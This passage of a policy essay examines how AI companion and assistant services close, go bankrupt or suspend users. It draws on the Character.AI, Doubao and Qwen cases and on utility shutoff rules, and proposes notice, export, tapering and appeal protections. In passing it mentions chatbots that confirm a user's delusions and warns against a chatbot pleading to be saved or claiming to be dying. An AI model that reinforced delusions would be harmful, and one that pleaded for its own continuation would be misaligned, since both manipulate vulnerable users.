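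Character.AI, a platform where users talk to invented characters, came closest to a planned taper. On 29 October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and said it would lower the limit over the following weeks. It was acting on safety concerns after a 14-year-old user's suicide, so it had a reason not to wait much longer. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that some users still described the change as "absolute hell". There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell whether the taper made the change any easier for users.

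Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, announced on 3 July that its characters would go offline on 15 July and that users would lose access to the related data after 15 October, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*. Users therefore had twelve days left to talk to a character, and then three months to view and export its settings and their old conversations, as Ma and Zhang (2026) report in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*. The two deadlines explain why Just Security reports ten days' warning while Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* describes a three-month grace period.

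During those three months users could also move a character to Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app. But the two apps' servers are not connected, and the characters often seemed different afterward. A user named Tang, who had used Doubao to develop characters for her stories, told Sixth Tone that she gave up because Maoxiang showed ads and its AI easily fell out of character. People had also used the closed features to learn languages, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026), so emotional dependence was not the only kind affected.

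Alibaba announced on 4 July that it would remove humanlike characters from its assistant, Qwen, on 10 July and the rest by 15 July. It said users would lose both the settings and their past conversations.

Article 20 of China's final rules, in City-Yuwa's translation, requires a provider that stops a humanlike service to tell users in advance or, if it can't, to announce the closure promptly. The article sets no minimum notice period, so a day's warning might comply. It took effect only on 15 July, after Doubao and Qwen had both given notice and Qwen had made its first closures. Companies had 96 days to prepare between the rules' publication and that date, but Doubao told its users only twelve days before the rules took effect.

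Li Linlin, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years, cried for days and said she never got to say goodbye (Fu, 2026, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations*). Twelve days would be enough time to say goodbye if a user saw the notice and believed it. Tang had heard about the rules in May but assumed they wouldn't affect Doubao.

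### When the company itself fails

A provider can also run out of money, and then nobody may be left to keep its promises. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company's statement, told users that everything still worked but that the platform would be "wound down" if no suitable buyer came forward. Users did not know whether they would keep their characters until seven weeks later, on 2 December, when *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named a buyer that will keep the platform running, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets.

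Selling a bankrupt AI service may keep its characters available, but it can also give the buyer users' private conversations. In Character.AI's bankruptcy, the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale of user data, as did 39 states and Washington, D.C. The judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. But a user who accepted that policy years ago may not want a new owner to read what she told a character about her marriage. The fairest course is to ask each user before the new owner gets access, and to delete the conversations of anyone who refuses. If someone doesn't reply, the company could keep their conversations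 locked for a few months in case they come back.

Knox and colleagues suggest insurance to keep a failed companion service running, or a contract that requires the company to publish its code. Either would have to be in place before the company got into trouble. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), a Chinese technology report. At that rate, three more months would have cost $24 million to $27 million, about half of what the two winning bids offered. A company that was only winding down could spend less by closing to new users and stopping development. Creditors would still be unlikely to volunteer the money, so a regulator that wants users to have three months' notice would have to make companies set it aside while they are financially healthy.

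### How utilities protect vulnerable customers

Electricity companies have had to plan for customers who can't safely lose service. Pennsylvania, where Metropolitan Edison cut off Catherine Jackson in 1971, now has detailed rules for these cases. If a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant certifies that someone in the home is seriously ill, or has a condition that losing power would make worse, the company must delay the shutoff for up to 30 days. The customer can renew the certificate, but only twice for the same debt if she isn't keeping up with her current bills.

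From December to March, companies there may not disconnect households with incomes up to 250% of the federal poverty level unless the state's utility commission allows it. In other months, they must try in good faith to agree on a payment plan that takes account of what the customer can afford. Customers can also name a relative or an agency to receive copies of any shut-off notice, which helps someone who is too ill or confused to open the mail.

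These protections don't erase the debt or cover fraud. Pennsylvania lets utilities disconnect people for tampering with a meter even in winter.

The medical certificate would carry over best to disability support. A clinician or disability organisation could confirm that a user relies on a chatbot to read, and the provider would then keep that function running while it dealt with the user's case. The certificate is less useful for companionship, because few doctors could confidently say that losing a particular character would make a patient ill, or that keeping it would not.

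Losing an AI service is worse at some times of year than at others. A provider that closes a product for its own reasons could avoid late December, when many clinics are shut and lonely people may feel most alone, and the two weeks before tax returns are due. This should apply only when the provider can choose the closing date.

A payment plan would help users who fall behind on a subscription. They could keep a basic version and access to their files while they catch up. Users responsible for minor misuse could similarly keep their accounts if they agree to specific conditions. Brenda Payton made this kind of agreement with her kidney specialist to continue her care. It failed, but it gave her another chance and gave him clear grounds for ending her care later.

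The comparison with utilities is imperfect because many utilities have no local competitor, and regulators usually let them recover the cost of these protections from other customers. People can also freeze without heating, while most can live without a chatbot. These differences are reasons not to make an AI provider supply its full service for months to someone who has broken its rules, but they are weaker reasons to refuse a man a few weeks of having his mail read aloud.

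### Protections that providers could offer

A company that chooses to close a companion service should give users time to collect their data and also let them keep talking to their characters for about three months. Doubao kept users' data for that long but ended the conversations after twelve days. A company that replaces the model in a general assistant could keep the old one available for the same period and show users the end date. It should keep to that date, because users who think a loss is reversible may spend months trying to undo it.

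**Gradual reduction.** Li, a postgraduate from Kunming who lost a character named Scaramouche, told Sixth Tone that she had once talked to him for more than five hours a day. An app could offer someone like her a daily limit of three hours, then one, then half an hour, over two months. No trial has shown that this works better than a clear final day, and we can't tell from studies of patients who stopped opioids whether it would for chatbot users. The provider should therefore let users choose between tapering and stopping on a date they pick. Tapering makes little sense for disability support. A blind man who uses the service for help with his post needs the same help every week, so he should keep all of it until a replacement works.

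During the final weeks, the chatbot should not claim to be dying or ask the user to save it. Someone who believes, as Seth Brunell did, that the software contains real beings might take such a plea as an emergency.

**Export of history and settings.** Users should get their conversations, the character's description and any saved memories in a format that other services can read. An export will satisfy some users. Poonsiriwong and colleagues quote one who had moved a companion from ChatGPT to another app and spoke of him as the same person. Others think the character and the model are inseparable. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," wrote one person in Lai's study. They have a point, because a character's behaviour also depends, as 爱范儿 notes, on the model, the memory system and the safety rules, none of which a transcript contains.

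A woman named Chen gave Doubao recordings of her former boyfriend so that her character could speak in his voice. A provider should return her messages, but it should ask whether he agreed before helping her move the imitation of his voice to another company. Exporting can also prolong grief, as it did for the user who kept reloading old conversations. Providers should warn people of this risk and let them put off the download, but the risk doesn't justify deleting their history.

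**Referral to human support.** Character.AI's bankruptcy notice linked to a page of support resources. The right referral depends on what the person is losing. A lonely user may want a support group, while a disabled user may need a service that reads documents over the phone. A freelancer probably just needs technical help moving her files. The provider should test the links and phone numbers before sending them, because someone who has just lost one source of help may not try again if a link or number doesn't work.

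**Limited access during an appeal.** A suspended user could keep a few functions unrelated to the suspected misuse. The translator could download her glossaries and the blind man could have a letter read aloud, but neither could use the model for anything else. For someone attached to a companion, access to old conversations may be enough for a week. If the appeal takes longer and the suspicion has nothing to do with the companion, the provider could add a short daily chat.

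### When the user is dangerous, or the service is hurting them

Suppose the blind man has also been using his chatbot to write threats to his former wife. His disability is no reason to let him continue. The provider should immediately stop him from writing anything with the chatbot and decide whether to tell the police. But it can still let him photograph a medicine label and hear it read aloud, because that doesn't help him make threats. If he starts photographing his former wife's letters to learn where she has moved, the provider should turn off the reading function too and give him the number of a human reading service.

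A taper would be wrong here because it would allow some threats to continue. It would also be wrong for a companion that confirms a user's delusions. If a character has persuaded a woman that her neighbours are poisoning her, eight more weeks of conversation with it could do serious damage, and so could a farewell scene. The provider should immediately replace that character with fixed text and a link to a person, as in a crisis, and close the rest of her account only if other chats begin to repeat the same story.

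These users should still get their data, except material that could help them hurt someone, such as the false psychological reports about Jane Doe. The woman should get her transcripts if she asks for them. She may read them as proof of the plot, but they may also help her doctor understand what happened.

The decision is harder when users are in no danger but seem worse off with the service. Chen had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with the character based on her former boyfriend. She told Sixth Tone that it had become an addiction and made her cling to the past. The closure took away the character but did not end her dependence on it. She was overwhelmed by grief, tried Maoxiang, and paid another platform to build a new copy of him.

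A serious objection to cutting users off for their own good is that they may move to a service with weaker safeguards. Just Security notes that many smaller companion apps kept running after the big ones closed their characters. If a provider thinks a user like Chen is being harmed, it will usually do better to tell her so, offer to reduce her use gradually and help her find someone to talk to. She may well accept, since she already thought of her use as an addiction.

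### Finding dependent users without watching them

To give dependent users special treatment, a provider has to know who they are. Scanning everyone's conversations for signs of dependence would be intrusive and often wrong. It would probably miss a blind man who depends on the service but mostly asks about electricity bills.

Many protections don't require the provider to identify which users depend on the service. If every user can export their history, a translator can get her glossaries without telling the company that her income depends on them. A company that sells AI companions can assume that some of its customers are attached to them, and give all customers three months' notice. An agent's records already show its unfinished tasks, so the provider doesn't need to ask the user about them.

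An AI provider can let users say in advance that they depend on the service. British energy companies keep a Priority Services Register. Customers who are disabled, seriously ill or otherwise vulnerable can join it to get extra help, such as early warning of planned power cuts. The provider could offer a similar register in its settings. Some people won't join, out of pride or because they don't expect to lose access, so the provider should also ask one question when it suspends an account: "Would losing access put your health, care or income at risk?"

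Fraudsters will answer yes, just as some users will fake a crisis, but they will gain little if answering yes gets them only a faster review and a few harmless functions. The provider can ask for a medical certificate or similar proof from anyone who wants more than that, or wants it for longer than a month.

The extra work would be manageable. Anthropic bans 63,000 accounts each day. If 1% of their owners answered yes and each case took ten minutes, the reviews would take 105 hours a day, the work of about fourteen people. If 10% answered yes, the company would need about 140 people, and might reasonably start with users who have long-standing accounts or have already joined the register.

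Providers should keep these answers from their marketing and product teams and delete them when the case is over. Otherwise, a company could use them to raise prices for customers who can't bear to leave.
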